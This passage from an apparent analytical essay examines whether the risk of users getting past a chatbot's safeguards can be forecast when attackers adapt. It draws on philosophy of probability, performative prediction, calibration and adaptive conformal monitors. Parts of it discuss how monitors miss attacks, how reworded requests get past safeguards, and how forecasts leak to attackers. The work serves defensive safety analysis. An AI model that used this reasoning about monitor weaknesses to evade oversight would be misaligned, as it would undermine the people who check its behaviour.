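|---|---|---|
| Skilled attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Other attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Y works about twice as often as X for both groups. X looks more dangerous to a defender who sees only the bottom row, but only because skilled attackers have mostly used it. Suppose the defender blocks X and everyone switches to Y. If each group keeps its own success rate, about 49% of attacks will now succeed, up from 29% before the change, while the defender would have expected 11% based on the bottom row.

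An AI company can guard against this mistake in ways the department could not. It can follow accounts over time to separate skilled users from the rest, although in this example it would have only 11 skilled attacks of type Y to learn from. It can also introduce a new safeguard for a random half of its accounts and watch what attackers do next, as long as they can't switch to accounts without the safeguard.

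None of this helps much with the most serious attacks. A company may log thousands of attempts by people who are curious or want to show off, but none by anyone who would use the information to kill. The few who would may be more patient, test more in private and choose different methods, so the company would know little more about their choices than the department knew about terrorists' choices.

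## Philosophical conditions for a meaningful probability

Ezell and colleagues could assign a probability to a terrorist attack because they defined probability as a degree of belief. Under other definitions, the same number might be false or meaningless. Suppose the company in the earlier examples says the next attempt to get past its chatbot's safeguard has a 2% chance of success. Philosophers disagree about what would make that statement true, and adaptive users cause a different problem for each answer.

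### Frequencies

In the simplest interpretation, an event's probability is its share of the cases that actually occur. The logician John Venn defined probability this way in 1876. If 20 of last month's 1,000 attempts to get past a safeguard succeeded, the probability of success was 2%. That figure is correct however much users adapted, but it describes only last month. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* points out that, under this definition, a coin tossed once would have a probability of heads of either 0 or 1, and a coin never tossed would have no defined probability. Likewise, a new safeguard would have no failure rate per attempt until somebody attacked it.

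The mathematician Richard von Mises instead defined a probability as the value that the frequency would approach if the trials went on forever. He required the frequency to settle at some value, and to settle at the same value in any endless series of trials that a gambler could pick out using only the earlier results, so that no betting system can work. A fair coin meets both conditions because it lands heads half the time even after three heads in a row.

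A user who repeats whatever worked last time can violate the gambling condition. Suppose an attempt succeeds 50% of the time if the previous one succeeded and 1% of the time if it failed. In the long run about 2% of attempts succeed, but someone who bets only on attempts that follow a success will win half the time. For von Mises, 2% is therefore not a probability. As long as the user's habits stay the same, a forecaster could fix this by using separate probabilities of 50% after a success and 1% after a failure. But if patches and discoveries keep changing both rates, the rates may never settle.

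Von Mises also thought it meaningless to speak of one person's probability of dying. By that standard, the company's statement about the next attempt would be meaningless even if no user adapted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this standard rules out too much. Von Mises's definition requires an infinite series, so it gives no probability for a million people either.

### Propensities

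Karl Popper wanted to explain what probability means for a single event, such as the decay of a particular radium atom within 1,600 years. In 1957 he proposed that a probability is a *propensity*, a disposition of a repeatable set-up to produce outcomes with a certain frequency. Charles Peirce had earlier described a die's chances as a property of the die, but Popper attributed them to the whole arrangement for throwing it.

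A company that presents a 2% failure rate per attempt as a property of its model is treating probability as Peirce did. But the rate also depends on who is making the attempt, so the set-up has to include the users. Popper's definition requires that set-up to be stable. A laboratory can keep it stable by freezing the model, its safeguards and an attack program with a fixed number of tries. If the program succeeds in 2% of runs, anyone with the same equipment can check that figure. When members of the public replace the program, the set-up may not stay stable, because they may use what they learned in one run to change what they do in the next.

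Popper later described propensities as properties of a whole situation, including how it is changing. Each attempt could then have its own chance of success, however much users adapt. But nobody can repeat the situation to measure that chance, and the philosopher Donald Gillies rejects such single-case propensities as untestable.

Gillies would keep objective probabilities for the natural sciences and use probabilities based on knowledge or belief in the social sciences. According to a blog summary, *Gillies’ Philosophical Theories of Probability, Chapter 9* (2014), this is because people in an economy often react to what others do or are likely to do, so their actions are not independent. The actions of chatbot users who share wordings are not independent either.

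### Degrees of belief

In the 1920s, Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy independently proposed measuring a person's degree of belief by the bets they would accept. *The subjective theory* (Gillies, 2000) describes the procedure. A person names a number for an event, and a psychologist then decides which side of the bet to take. Someone who names 2% must be willing to buy or sell, for €2, a ticket that pays €100 if the event happens. Since they don't know whether they will be buying or selling, they gain nothing by naming a number that is too high or too low.

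The prices also have to be consistent with each other. Suppose an official at the company values a ticket on "the first failure next month will involve text" at €2 and one on "the first failure next month will involve an image" at €3, but values a ticket that pays out in either case at €4. A trader could sell the official the two separate tickets for €5 and buy the combined one for €4. Whatever happens next month, the payouts cancel and the trader keeps €1. Philosophers call such a set of bets a *Dutch book*, and nobody can make one against a person whose prices obey the rules of probability.

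In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed that a person's probabilities can be inferred from their choices, without explicit bets. If the choices are consistent in certain ways, exactly one set of probabilities fits them, together with a scale for how much the person values each outcome.

People can have degrees of belief about adaptive users as easily as about dice, and can revise those beliefs every day. The betting test is less reliable for adaptive users, because the person on the other side of the bet may be able to cause the event. An attacker who has found a wording that defeats the safeguard could buy tickets at €2 each and then make it fail. An official who suspects this might refuse to sell for less than €100, even while thinking that a failure is unlikely if nobody bets. Ramsey recognized that making a bet can change a person's opinion. A common solution is to ask what price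 the person considers fair, whether or not they would trade at it.

Consistency alone also allows almost any probability. One official can say 2% and another 60% without either being open to a Dutch book. The public would then learn what an official thinks, but not whether the safeguard works. Ramsey suggested judging habits of belief by how well they match the facts. If someone sees a yellow toadstool, their best degree of belief that it is unwholesome is the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. A calibrated forecast meets the same standard, but checking calibration takes many similar cases, and there may be too few when users adapt.

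### How de Finetti connected belief and frequency

De Finetti thought that probabilities were only degrees of belief, yet he could explain why people should learn from frequencies. Suppose someone considers an unlimited series of attempts exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't matter. De Finetti proved that this person's probability for any particular sequence with k successes in n attempts must have the form

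∫ θ^k × (1 − θ)^(n − k) dF(θ),

where θ runs from 0 to 1 and F is a probability distribution. Someone who believed that the safeguard had a fixed but unknown failure rate θ, and that the attempts were independent at that rate, would use the same formula, with F describing their beliefs about the rate. So a person who regards the attempts as exchangeable will forecast as if there were a true rate to discover, even if they don't believe in one.

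Such people will also come to agree, given enough data. Suppose two forecasters both start at 50%. After k successes in n attempts, one forecasts (k + 1)/(n + 2) for the next attempt and the other, who is slower to change, forecasts (k + 50)/(n + 100). After 20 successes in 1,000 attempts, they forecast 2.1% and 6.4%. After 2,000 in 100,000, they both forecast 2.0%. Only someone who had ruled out rates near 2% from the start would still disagree. Galavotti argues in *The notion of subjective probability in the works of Ramsey and de Finetti* that exchangeability, by linking frequency and belief, helped the subjective theory gain credibility among statisticians.

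A user's attempts are not exchangeable if the user learns from them. If a user succeeds 50% of the time after a success and 1% of the time after a failure, the sequence success, success, failure is 50 times as likely as success, failure, success, whereas exchangeability requires the two to be equally likely. A forecaster who assumes exchangeability will settle on a 2% chance of success, although the correct forecast is always 50% or 1%, depending on the previous attempt. More data will only make this forecaster more confident in the 2%. If they are certain of exchangeability, no data in the log can correct them, because they count the successes and failures but ignore their order.

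De Finetti also studied *partial exchangeability*, in which order doesn't matter within groups of events. A forecaster could put attempts that follow a success in one group and attempts that follow a failure in another, and learn a success rate for each. This works for a user with fixed habits. But when someone discovers a new wording, attempts that use it belong in a new group with no data.

### Knight, Keynes and Ellsberg

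In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight argued that people cannot always put a number on how likely an outcome is. Champagne makers can treat burst bottles as a fixed cost because they lose a fairly constant share each year. But many business decisions, Knight argued, are too unusual to group with similar cases and count the results, and he reserved the word "uncertainty" for these. The made-up facts in ChatGPT's answers resemble the burst bottles, while the first use of a new kind of attack is closer to the unusual business decision.

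John Maynard Keynes, in *A Treatise on Probability*, described probability as a logical relation between evidence and a conclusion. Keynes thought that some of these relations have no numerical value and that people cannot always say which of two is greater. If the barometer is high but the clouds are black, there may be no answer to whether rain is more likely than not. A company might have similarly mixed evidence if its safeguard has withstood a million attempts to bypass it but a competitor's similar safeguard failed yesterday.

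Ramsey replied that he could not perceive any such logical relations, and he suspected that others couldn't either, because they agreed so little about them. This is a good objection to Keynes's definition of probability, but it doesn't show that mixed evidence always supports an exact number.

In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described a choice that seems hard to explain with exact probabilities. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. Another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whether the winning colour is red or black. If they had a single probability for each colour, preferring the first urn for red would mean they thought red had less than a 50% chance in the second, and preferring it for black would mean the same for black. The two chances have to add up to 100%, so no single set of probabilities fits both preferences.

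Supporters of Savage's theory, often called Bayesians, say that such people are making a mistake. Howard Raiffa pointed out that anyone facing the unknown urn can toss a coin to decide which colour to bet on, which gives them a 50% chance of winning whatever the mixture. This answers Ellsberg's example, but a company that releases a chatbot can't use a coin toss to choose its side of the bet, because it always loses if the safeguard fails.

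A more general Bayesian reply is that people can't avoid betting. Ramsey observed that anyone who goes to the station is betting that a train will run. Suppose a failure would cost the company €1 million and postponing the release would cost €20,000. The company has to decide whether to release the chatbot even if it refuses to estimate the probability of failure. If it wants to minimize expected cost and releases the chatbot, it is acting as if that probability were below 2%.

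But the decision shows only that the company acted as if the probability were below 2%. Someone whose evidence supports any figure from 1% to 6% would also have to choose between releasing the chatbot and postponing it, and might choose either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that preferences that satisfy conditions like Savage's can also be described without probabilities. An observer can therefore attribute odds to the company because it had to act, but can't infer from this that the company had good evidence for them.

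A forecaster can doubt exact probabilities without doubting exchangeability. *De Finetti Meets Ellsberg* outlines a model that keeps exchangeability but drops the Bayesian requirement of a single set of probabilities. When users adapt to an AI system, a forecaster has reason to doubt both exchangeability and the exact probabilities.

### One failure, several rates

Even a forecaster with plenty of data has to decide which past cases to count. In the rewording experiment by Angell and colleagues, Phi-4's chance of answering one dangerous request was about one in a million with one wording and 19% with another. If people used the experiment's 26 wordings equally often, its chance of answering the next person would be at least 0.7%. Each figure is right for its own *reference class*, the group of cases from which the forecaster takes the frequency.

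Narrowing the reference class makes its cases more similar to the next attempt but leaves less data. A class that matches the next attempt in every detail, including the user, the wording and the minute, contains only that attempt. Insurers face the same trade-off when they group drivers, but attackers, unlike drivers, tend to switch to the kinds of attempt that succeed more often.

Philosophers usually treat the reference class problem as a problem for those who define probability as frequency. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it affects every theory of probability informative enough to guide people's expectations. For example, a propensity depends on how one describes the set-up. Hájek's partial solution is to treat all probabilities as conditional, so that "19%" is incomplete without a condition such as "given this wording". But this doesn't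 tell a company which condition to use when making a decision.

*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the reference class problem across a large number of predictions, although they cannot solve it for an individual one. For example, a company that forecasts the success of 100,000 attempted attacks can check whether those it rated at 2% succeeded about 2% of the time, both overall and in each large group of users. This check cannot establish the right probability for an attacker who belongs to none of those groups.

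### Which estimates could persuade a sceptic?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject published probabilities of human extinction from AI as a basis for policy. They believe that a democratic government should not restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so a forecaster must be able to persuade a sceptic. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways to do this and argue that all of them fail.

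An inductive estimate relies on similar past events. Car insurers can make such estimates because the choice of which past accidents to use might change the result by only about 20%. For human extinction from AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, none of these helps to predict whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

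A deductive estimate relies on a theory. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and understand how size relates to frequency, so they can estimate the chance of an impact larger than any they have observed. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and how governments will respond to it.

That leaves subjective estimates, which vary widely. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more. The lowest quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to read from the published graph.

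Narayanan and Kapoor argue that past accuracy can't show whom to trust either. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never forecasts below 1%, even when the true probability is one in a million. If the two forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster had the higher score under a logarithmic scoring rule. Under the Brier score, another common rule, it would take about a trillion.

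Much of this argument does not apply to failures that a company logs every day. Recent conversations provide a reference class, and OpenAI's forecasts from them were off by a median factor of 1.5. That error is larger than the 20% for car insurance, but far smaller than the differences between estimates of extinction risk.

A company can also compare forecasters much faster. The figure of a hundred million is so high partly because the two forecasters judge different events. If they judged the same events, about 100,000 forecasts would be enough with either scoring rule, or about 1,000 if those events all had true probabilities below 1%. Even if a forecaster never gives a probability below one in 10,000, about 100,000 forecasts of events rarer than that would be enough to reveal the error. The example chatbot receives 100,000 requests in under three hours. These calculations assume independent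 events, so the comparison would take much longer if failures came in bursts.

The sceptic's objections are stronger for a serious attack of a new kind, because it has no obvious reference class and nobody has a track record of predicting such attacks. Extrapolating from near misses resembles the method used for asteroids, but attackers, unlike asteroids, search for weak points. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to companies using forecasts for their own decisions, but they think a regulator who wanted to ban a chatbot because of the same forecast would have to justify doing so to people who disagree.

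Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. This is itself a forecast about an unprecedented event, so a sceptic could demand the same justification for it.

### When nobody can list the outcomes

*AI-related Risk and Uncertainty* (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, 2024) uses the term *severe uncertainty* for situations in which people can't meaningfully quantify what they don't know. Its main example is general-purpose AI, because people can use it for so many things. Anyone can foresee that somebody will get such a system to write malicious software, but Zanotti and colleagues see no clear way to give this a probability before large-scale deployment. OpenAI's replays can forecast many ordinary failures before release, but they hardly cover deliberate misuse like this.

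Knight thought people could at least list the possible events, even if they could not assign probabilities to them. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that for the most advanced AI systems nobody can complete the list. It divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that somebody has imagined and those that nobody has thought of. Analysts who study only past events leave out both the imagined and the unknown ones.

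To lengthen the list, Carpenter and colleagues propose a process based on an exercise by the US government's terrorism insurance programme, which asked insurers to estimate their losses from an invented attack on Atlanta. It has four steps:

1. A team writes a detailed story about a catastrophe, preferably including points at which somebody could have prevented it.
2. A separate group of underwriters, the specialists who price insurance, estimates how often such an event would happen and how much damage it would do.
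3. Meanwhile, the underwriters update their estimates for catastrophes that have actually occurred.
4. The team combines the estimates, publishes them with the story and starts on another story.

The expected annual loss from a scenario is λ × ξ, where λ is how often it happens per year and ξ is the average loss each time. If λ is 1% and ξ is €100 million, the expected loss is €1 million a year. Analysts who don't write scenarios have some probability π of thinking of this one anyway. They include the €1 million only if they think of it, so on average they underestimate the loss by (1 − π) × λ × ξ, which is €700,000 if π is 30%.

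This calculation assumes that the underwriters' estimates are correct on average. If they badly overestimate the danger, analysts who never heard the story may be closer to the truth. Carpenter and colleagues keep the two groups separate partly because underwriters who did not write a story can be more sceptical of it. This precaution is sensible, but insurers in the Atlanta exercise were asked to estimate losses, not the probability of the attack, so the exercise is little evidence that underwriters can estimate such probabilities.

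The process also fits adaptive users poorly. In the mathematical model, catastrophes of each type arrive at a constant average rate regardless of past events, but a successful attack may encourage imitators. Publishing a story could also give attackers ideas or prompt defenders to act, and either would change the probability the underwriters had just estimated.

People can have a degree of belief about the total damage from AI systems even if their list of the ways it could happen is incomplete. For example, they can bet on whether the damage will exceed €1 billion next year without knowing what would cause it. But they can't calculate the probability by summing over all the ways it could happen.

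When failures are common, a company can use its log to estimate how incomplete its list of failure kinds is. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a method, based on an idea of Alan Turing's, for estimating the chance that the next observation will be of a kind never seen before. That chance is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of observations. If a log of 1,000 failures includes 20 kinds that appeared only once, the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is about 2%. This estimate also depends on exchangeability, so it will be too low if attackers start looking for new kinds of failure.

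## Forecasts that stay valid when people react to them

A ranking of likely attacks becomes inaccurate if attackers avoid the ones it ranks highest. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern saw the same problem in economic forecasts. He thought accurate public forecasts were generally impossible because people who hear a forecast can act in ways that make it false. Supporters of the fourth view reply that a forecaster can often allow for the reaction in advance. Computer scientists now use the term *performative prediction* for a prediction that changes the outcome it predicts because people act on it.

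### Allowing for the reaction

The chatbot company might publish an estimate q of the chance that somebody will get past its safeguard on a given day. Suppose a higher estimate makes staff and customers more watchful, so that the actual chance is

g(q) = 0.3 − 0.2q.

An estimate of 30% is too high, because publishing it lowers the actual chance to 24%. An estimate of 24% is slightly too low, because the actual chance is then 25.2%. The company finds an estimate that is still right after publication by solving g(q) = q, which gives q = 0.3/1.2, or 25%.

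Two papers from 1954 showed that, for a wide range of reactions, some published estimate will still be correct after people react to it. Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* used the example of market prices, and Herbert Simon's paper used election polls, which can attract voters to the leader or to the underdog. For a single probability, if the company publishes 0%, the actual chance can't be lower than the estimate, and if it publishes 100%, the actual chance can't be higher. So if the actual chance changes without jumps as the published estimate changes, the two must be equal at some value from 0% to 100%. Both papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends this argument to forecasts of several quantities at once.

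The theorem doesn't give a method for finding the estimate. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that forecasters would need to know exactly how people will react, including how far they will believe the forecast. But in the example, the company could find the estimate by trial and error. If it publishes 30%, it measures 24%, and if it then publishes 24%, it measures 25.2%. The error falls from 6 percentage points to 1.2, and each later error is also a fifth of the one before.

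Trial and error is harder when people react more strongly. With g(q) = 0.6 − 1.4q, the correct estimate is again 25%, but the same procedure gives 30%, 18%, 35% and 11%, moving further from 25% each time. The company can fix this by publishing the average of its last estimate and the rate it then measured, which gives 30%, 24% and 25.2%. In both cases, people have to keep reacting in the same way while the company learns, and each rate takes many days to measure.

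When people react to a forecast, more than one answer can sometimes be correct. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks an AI system how likely her startup is to succeed. Investors will read the answer too, and answers of 10%, 80% and 90% would each make themselves true. Choosing between them is a decision about the startup's future, and Heitzig worries that an AI system could learn to make it for its own ends. A chatbot's risk estimate could also be self-fulfilling if attackers target chatbots with a reputation for being weak. The company behind the chatbot would then have an obvious reason to publish the lowest correct estimate, which would also benefit the public if people believed it.

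### When no single estimate is right

Now suppose attackers strike only on days when the published estimate is below 10%, because they expect a higher one to put everybody on guard. Somebody gets past the safeguard on 40% of the days when they strike and on 2% of the others, so every estimate below 10% is too low and every estimate of 10% or more is too high. The argument from 1954 fails here because g jumps from above the estimate to below it without equaling it.

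A correct public prediction may not exist even when there are no attackers. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that this can happen in otherwise well-behaved model economies unless the prediction uses only a very narrow class of data.

The company could still publish a true forecast by giving an upper bound, such as "at most 10%". If attackers treated this like an estimate of 10%, they would stay away and the actual chance would be only 2%. *Performative Risk Control* (2025) sets a system's threshold in a similar way, looking for the most aggressive setting that keeps the expected loss within an agreed limit, even though deployment changes the data.

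Forecasters can also attach conditions, as climate scientists do when they forecast temperatures for several levels of pollution. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) proposes such forecasts when no unconditional forecast can be correct. The company would publish 40% for days when attackers strike and 2% for days when they don't. But it would not be forecasting whether attackers will strike, and if they never did, nobody could check the 40%.

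Heitzig proposes that the forecaster report a set of values. Whichever part of the set people act on, the outcome must be in the set, and each value in the set must be the outcome when people act on some part of it. Heitzig proves that a smallest such set always exists, even when g jumps. If attackers also strike on days when the company publishes nothing, the set here contains only 2% and 40%. This forecast is correct, but it leaves an insurer with a twentyfold range of risk.

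### Choosing the forecast at random

A forecast is *calibrated* if its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Foster and Vohra treated forecasting as a game against an opponent who controls the outcomes. They showed that the opponent can always keep a forecaster who follows a fixed rule from being calibrated, but that a forecaster who chooses forecasts partly at random can be calibrated in the long run whatever the opponent does.

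Dean Foster published a simple procedure the following year. The forecaster uses a list of closely spaced probabilities, such as 0%, 1%, 2%, up to 100%, and keeps a running total of the errors made with each. Because a forecast of 0% can never be too high and one of 100% can never be too low, the list must contain either a forecast with almost no accumulated error or two neighbours with errors in opposite directions. In the second case, the forecaster chooses between the neighbours at random.

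For example, suppose days with a forecast of 9% have had six more failures than expected, and days with a forecast of 10% have had three fewer. The forecaster chooses 9% with probability 3/9 and 10% with probability 6/9. A failure today would make the record worse if the forecast is 9% and better if it is 10%, and a day without a failure would do the opposite. With these probabilities, the two effects nearly cancel on average, so the opponent gains almost nothing by causing or preventing a failure.

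The guarantee requires that the opponent act without knowing which forecast was drawn that day. An opponent who knew could cause a failure whenever the forecast was 9% and never when it was 10%, which would make both errors grow. The opponent may still know the procedure, all past forecasts and outcomes, and even the odds of today's draw. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) describes an adversary "who sees all activity of the forecaster except the randomization".

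A published estimate does not meet this condition if attackers can read it before they act. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (Foster and Hart, 2018) calls such forecasts "leaky". An opponent who causes the event whenever the forecast is below 50%, and prevents it otherwise, keeps the average error at 50 percentage points or more forever. The company could meet the condition by giving each day's estimate to its insurer in confidence and publishing it afterwards. Even then, attackers might guess the estimate if the company visibly puts more staff on watch.

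Foster and Hart offer a weaker guarantee for leaky forecasts, which people may know in advance. *Smooth calibration* groups forecasts that are almost the same. Suppose a forecaster says 30.01% on 200 days, of which 10 are rainy, and 29.99% on 100 days, of which 80 are rainy. Both forecasts are badly wrong, but it rained on 90 of the 300 days, or 30%, so the forecaster is smoothly calibrated. Foster and Hart prove that a forecaster can always achieve this in the long run without choosing forecasts at random.

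For the attackers who strike when the announced risk is below 10%, the company could announce 9.99% on 21% of days and 10% on the rest. Somebody would get past the safeguard on 40% of the days when it announced 9.99% and on 2% of the others, or about 10% of all days. Rounded to the nearest percentage point, every forecast would be 10%, so the company's record would look excellent. But an insurer who relied on the 10% would be wrong by 30 percentage points on the days with the lower forecast and by 8 on the others.

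Calibration can also take a long time. Gupta and Ramdas prove that, in general, the error of randomized forecasts shrinks no faster than about 1/√T, where T is the number of forecasts. If the company forecasts once a day, reducing the error to about one percentage point could take 10,000 days, or 27 years.

### Calibrated forecasts that explain nothing

A forecast can be calibrated without being useful. Foster and Hart (2023) compare two forecasters in a place where it rains every other day. One correctly alternates between a 100% and a 0% chance of rain, and the other always says 50%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the first helps people decide when to carry an umbrella.

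A stricter standard, *multicalibration*, requires forecasts to be right on average within each of many groups as well as overall. The groups might be new accounts, requests in a particular language or requests to write code. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that forecasters can always find multicalibrated forecasts efficiently, even when people react to them and even when the reaction has jumps. The method has three steps:

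1. For each candidate forecast, an algorithm adds up its past errors, giving more weight to similar cases and to past forecasts close to the candidate. It publishes the forecast for which this sum is zero. If there is none, it publishes 0% or 100%, whichever counteracts the past errors.
2. People react, the algorithm records the outcome, and it repeats the process for n rounds.
3. From then on, the forecaster picks one of the n rounds at random for each new case and uses the forecasting rule from that round.

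The remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, as it would if nobody reacted. The first step requires no theory of how people behave. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) describes such predictions as derived "not by prognostication but by correcting past mistakes".

The third step works only if people keep reacting to each forecast as they did during the n rounds, and if the forecast doesn't change which cases come up, though it may affect their outcomes. A published safety figure could easily break both conditions, because it may change who attacks and what they send. The second step is more robust, because the errors over the n rounds balance out even if an opponent sees each forecast first and keeps changing tactics. But that result covers only those n rounds, not later ones.

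Perdomo also shows how poor a multicalibrated forecast can be. In the example, an event becomes one percentage point more likely than forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point less likely if it is higher:

| Forecast | Actual chance | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 0.01 |
| 50% | 51% | 0.25 |
| Just over 50% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 99% | 0.01 |

No single forecast is exactly right. A forecaster who alternates at random between 50% and just over 50% is almost perfectly calibrated, but these forecasts explain none of the variation in outcomes and have the largest squared error of any in the example. The forecaster would not notice this from the data, because 50% is the best forecast when the event happens half the time. Researchers call such a forecast *performatively stable*. A *performatively optimal* forecast has the smallest error after accounting for each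 forecast's effect on the outcome, which here means forecasting 0% or 100%. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a similar result by Oesterheld and colleagues, who found that self-consistent forecasts usually exist but their scores can be arbitrarily bad.

Minimizing the squared error would not make a chatbot safe either. If the event is a safety failure, a forecast of 0% leads to failures on 1% of days, and a forecast of 100% leads to failures on 99%. The two forecasts are equally accurate, so a forecaster paid only for accuracy would have no reason to prefer the 0% forecast.

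### Correcting a monitor after every mistake

A forecaster can give a set of possible answers instead of a probability. For example, a monitor that sorts requests to the chatbot into 14 kinds, one safe and 13 dangerous, might output "safe or fraud" for an unclear request. *Conformal prediction* makes such sets contain the right label a chosen share of the time, say 90%. Testers take a batch of past requests, score how badly the right label for each one fitted the monitor's predictions, and set a cut-off that would have included 90% of those labels. This works for the next request if it is exchangeable with the past ones, which it won't be if users are adapting.

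Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drop that assumption and adjust the cut-off after every case. Let α be the share of misses the company will accept and αₜ the setting at time t. Let errₜ be 1 if the set missed the right label and 0 if it didn't. The next setting is

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where γ is the step size, 0.005 in their experiments. A lower setting produces larger sets. If α is 10%, a miss lowers the setting by 0.0045 and a hit raises it by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss.

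After T cases, the share of misses differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(Tγ).

With a starting setting of 10%, the share of misses after 10,000 cases must be between 8.2% and 11.8%. This follows because the setting always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. If it falls below zero, the set includes every label and can't miss, so the setting rises again. If it goes above one, the set is empty and always misses, so the setting falls. The setting's total change is γ times the difference between αT and the number of misses, so that difference is bounded too.

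This proof makes no assumptions about where the cases come from, so the guarantee holds even if attackers see every set and use it to choose their next request. In this respect, it is stronger than the guarantee for randomized forecasts.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on how much stock prices fluctuate from day to day, aiming for prediction sets that contained the actual value 90% of the time. With a fixed setting, the sets for the American mortgage company Fannie Mae missed far too often during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive setting, the hit rate stayed close to 90%. But they averaged that rate over two years of trading at a time, so it could stay near 90% even if the sets missed on most days of a particular week.

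### How strong a reaction a method can tolerate

Adaptive conformal inference guarantees the share of misses over a sequence of past cases. A company may instead want prediction sets that will stay valid after it has retrained its system and users have finished adapting. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) studies this problem. Let L measure how much the distribution of cases can change when the predictor changes. If L is below 1, the amount of data needed for a given accuracy grows by a factor of roughly 1/(1 − L)². In the first example, where g(q) = 0.3 − 0.2q, L is 0.2 and the company would need about 1.6 times as much data. If L were 0.5, it would need four times as much, and if L were 0.9, a hundred times as much.

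If L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee sets that are both valid and informative in every such situation. In one of the paper's constructions, the actual chance of an event is always slightly above the forecast, and in another it is always slightly below. If the gap is one percentage point and the forecast is 50%, the actual chance is 51% in the first case and 49% in the second, so the two cases are hard to tell apart. But a forecaster who keeps updating will end up forecasting 99% in the first case and 1% in the second. A set that includes only one outcome will be badly wrong in one of the two cases.

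This doesn't contradict Perdomo's result, which guarantees only that forecasts match outcomes on average, not that they are informative. The impossibility result also concerns the worst case. In the earlier example with g(q) = 0.6 − 1.4q, L is 1.4, but the company could still find the correct estimate by averaging. Mahrous and Di Pietro's constructions are difficult because people's reactions reinforce the forecast, so a tiny gap can accumulate over many updates.

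### What long-run guarantees are worth for safety

A guarantee about the error rate across all requests may not protect anyone from the dangerous ones. The example chatbot receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are attacks. A monitor that is allowed to get 10% of labels wrong can make 100,000 mistakes a day, so it could mislabel every attack and still meet its target. *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth, 2025) shows that related methods can guarantee the share of hits separately for each of several groups, even against an opponent. But the monitor has to know which group a request belongs to before it answers. That is possible for new accounts, but the company relies on the monitor to recognize attacks.

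The company could instead set a much stricter target, such as one miss in a million. With Gibbs and Candès's step size, the bound would rule out a miss rate above two in a million only after about 200 million requests. A single miss would push the setting so far below zero that the monitor would have to list every label for about the next million requests. If the company blocks any request that might be dangerous, this would shut down its chatbot for a day. A step size of one in ten million would avoid the shutdown, but the same guarantee would take ten trillion requests.

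These methods also need quick feedback on whether each answer was right. Somebody can check a weather forecast the next day, but a company may never learn that a user got dangerous information out of its chatbot. If nobody notices a miss, the rule counts it as a hit and makes the sets smaller. The method keeps the share of recorded misses at 10%, so if the company records only half of its misses, the true share will settle at about 20%.

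*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that needs less checking. For each request, the monitor either answers or obtains the correct label, for example from a human reviewer. It receives no feedback on its own answers. It selects requests for labeling at random, so attackers can't predict which cases a reviewer will see. Over a million requests, it would need labels for about 1%. With 32 possible settings, its expected share of hits would be at most 4.7 percentage points below the target, even if every labeled request counted as a miss.

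They tested the method on 6,404 requests that had been reworded to get past safeguards. The underlying classifier was trained only on ordinary requests, and its accuracy fell from 79% on those to 59% on the reworded ones. With a target of 75% and 64 settings, the monitor's sets contained the right label 72% of the time, with an average of three labels per set. For so few requests, the formula guarantees only about 48%. The guarantee also assumes that the whole sequence of requests is fixed in advance. It therefore covers attackers who know the classifier and the method, but not users who change their requests in response to what the monitor does.

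The rules of Foster, Perdomo, and Gibbs and Candès all adjust in response to errors, so even perfect feedback comes too late if the first error is a catastrophe. A single catastrophe also barely changes the average error. If a forecaster announces a 0% chance of disaster every day and the disaster comes on the thousandth day, the calibration error over those thousand days is a tenth of a percentage point.

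## How quickly attacks and defences change after release

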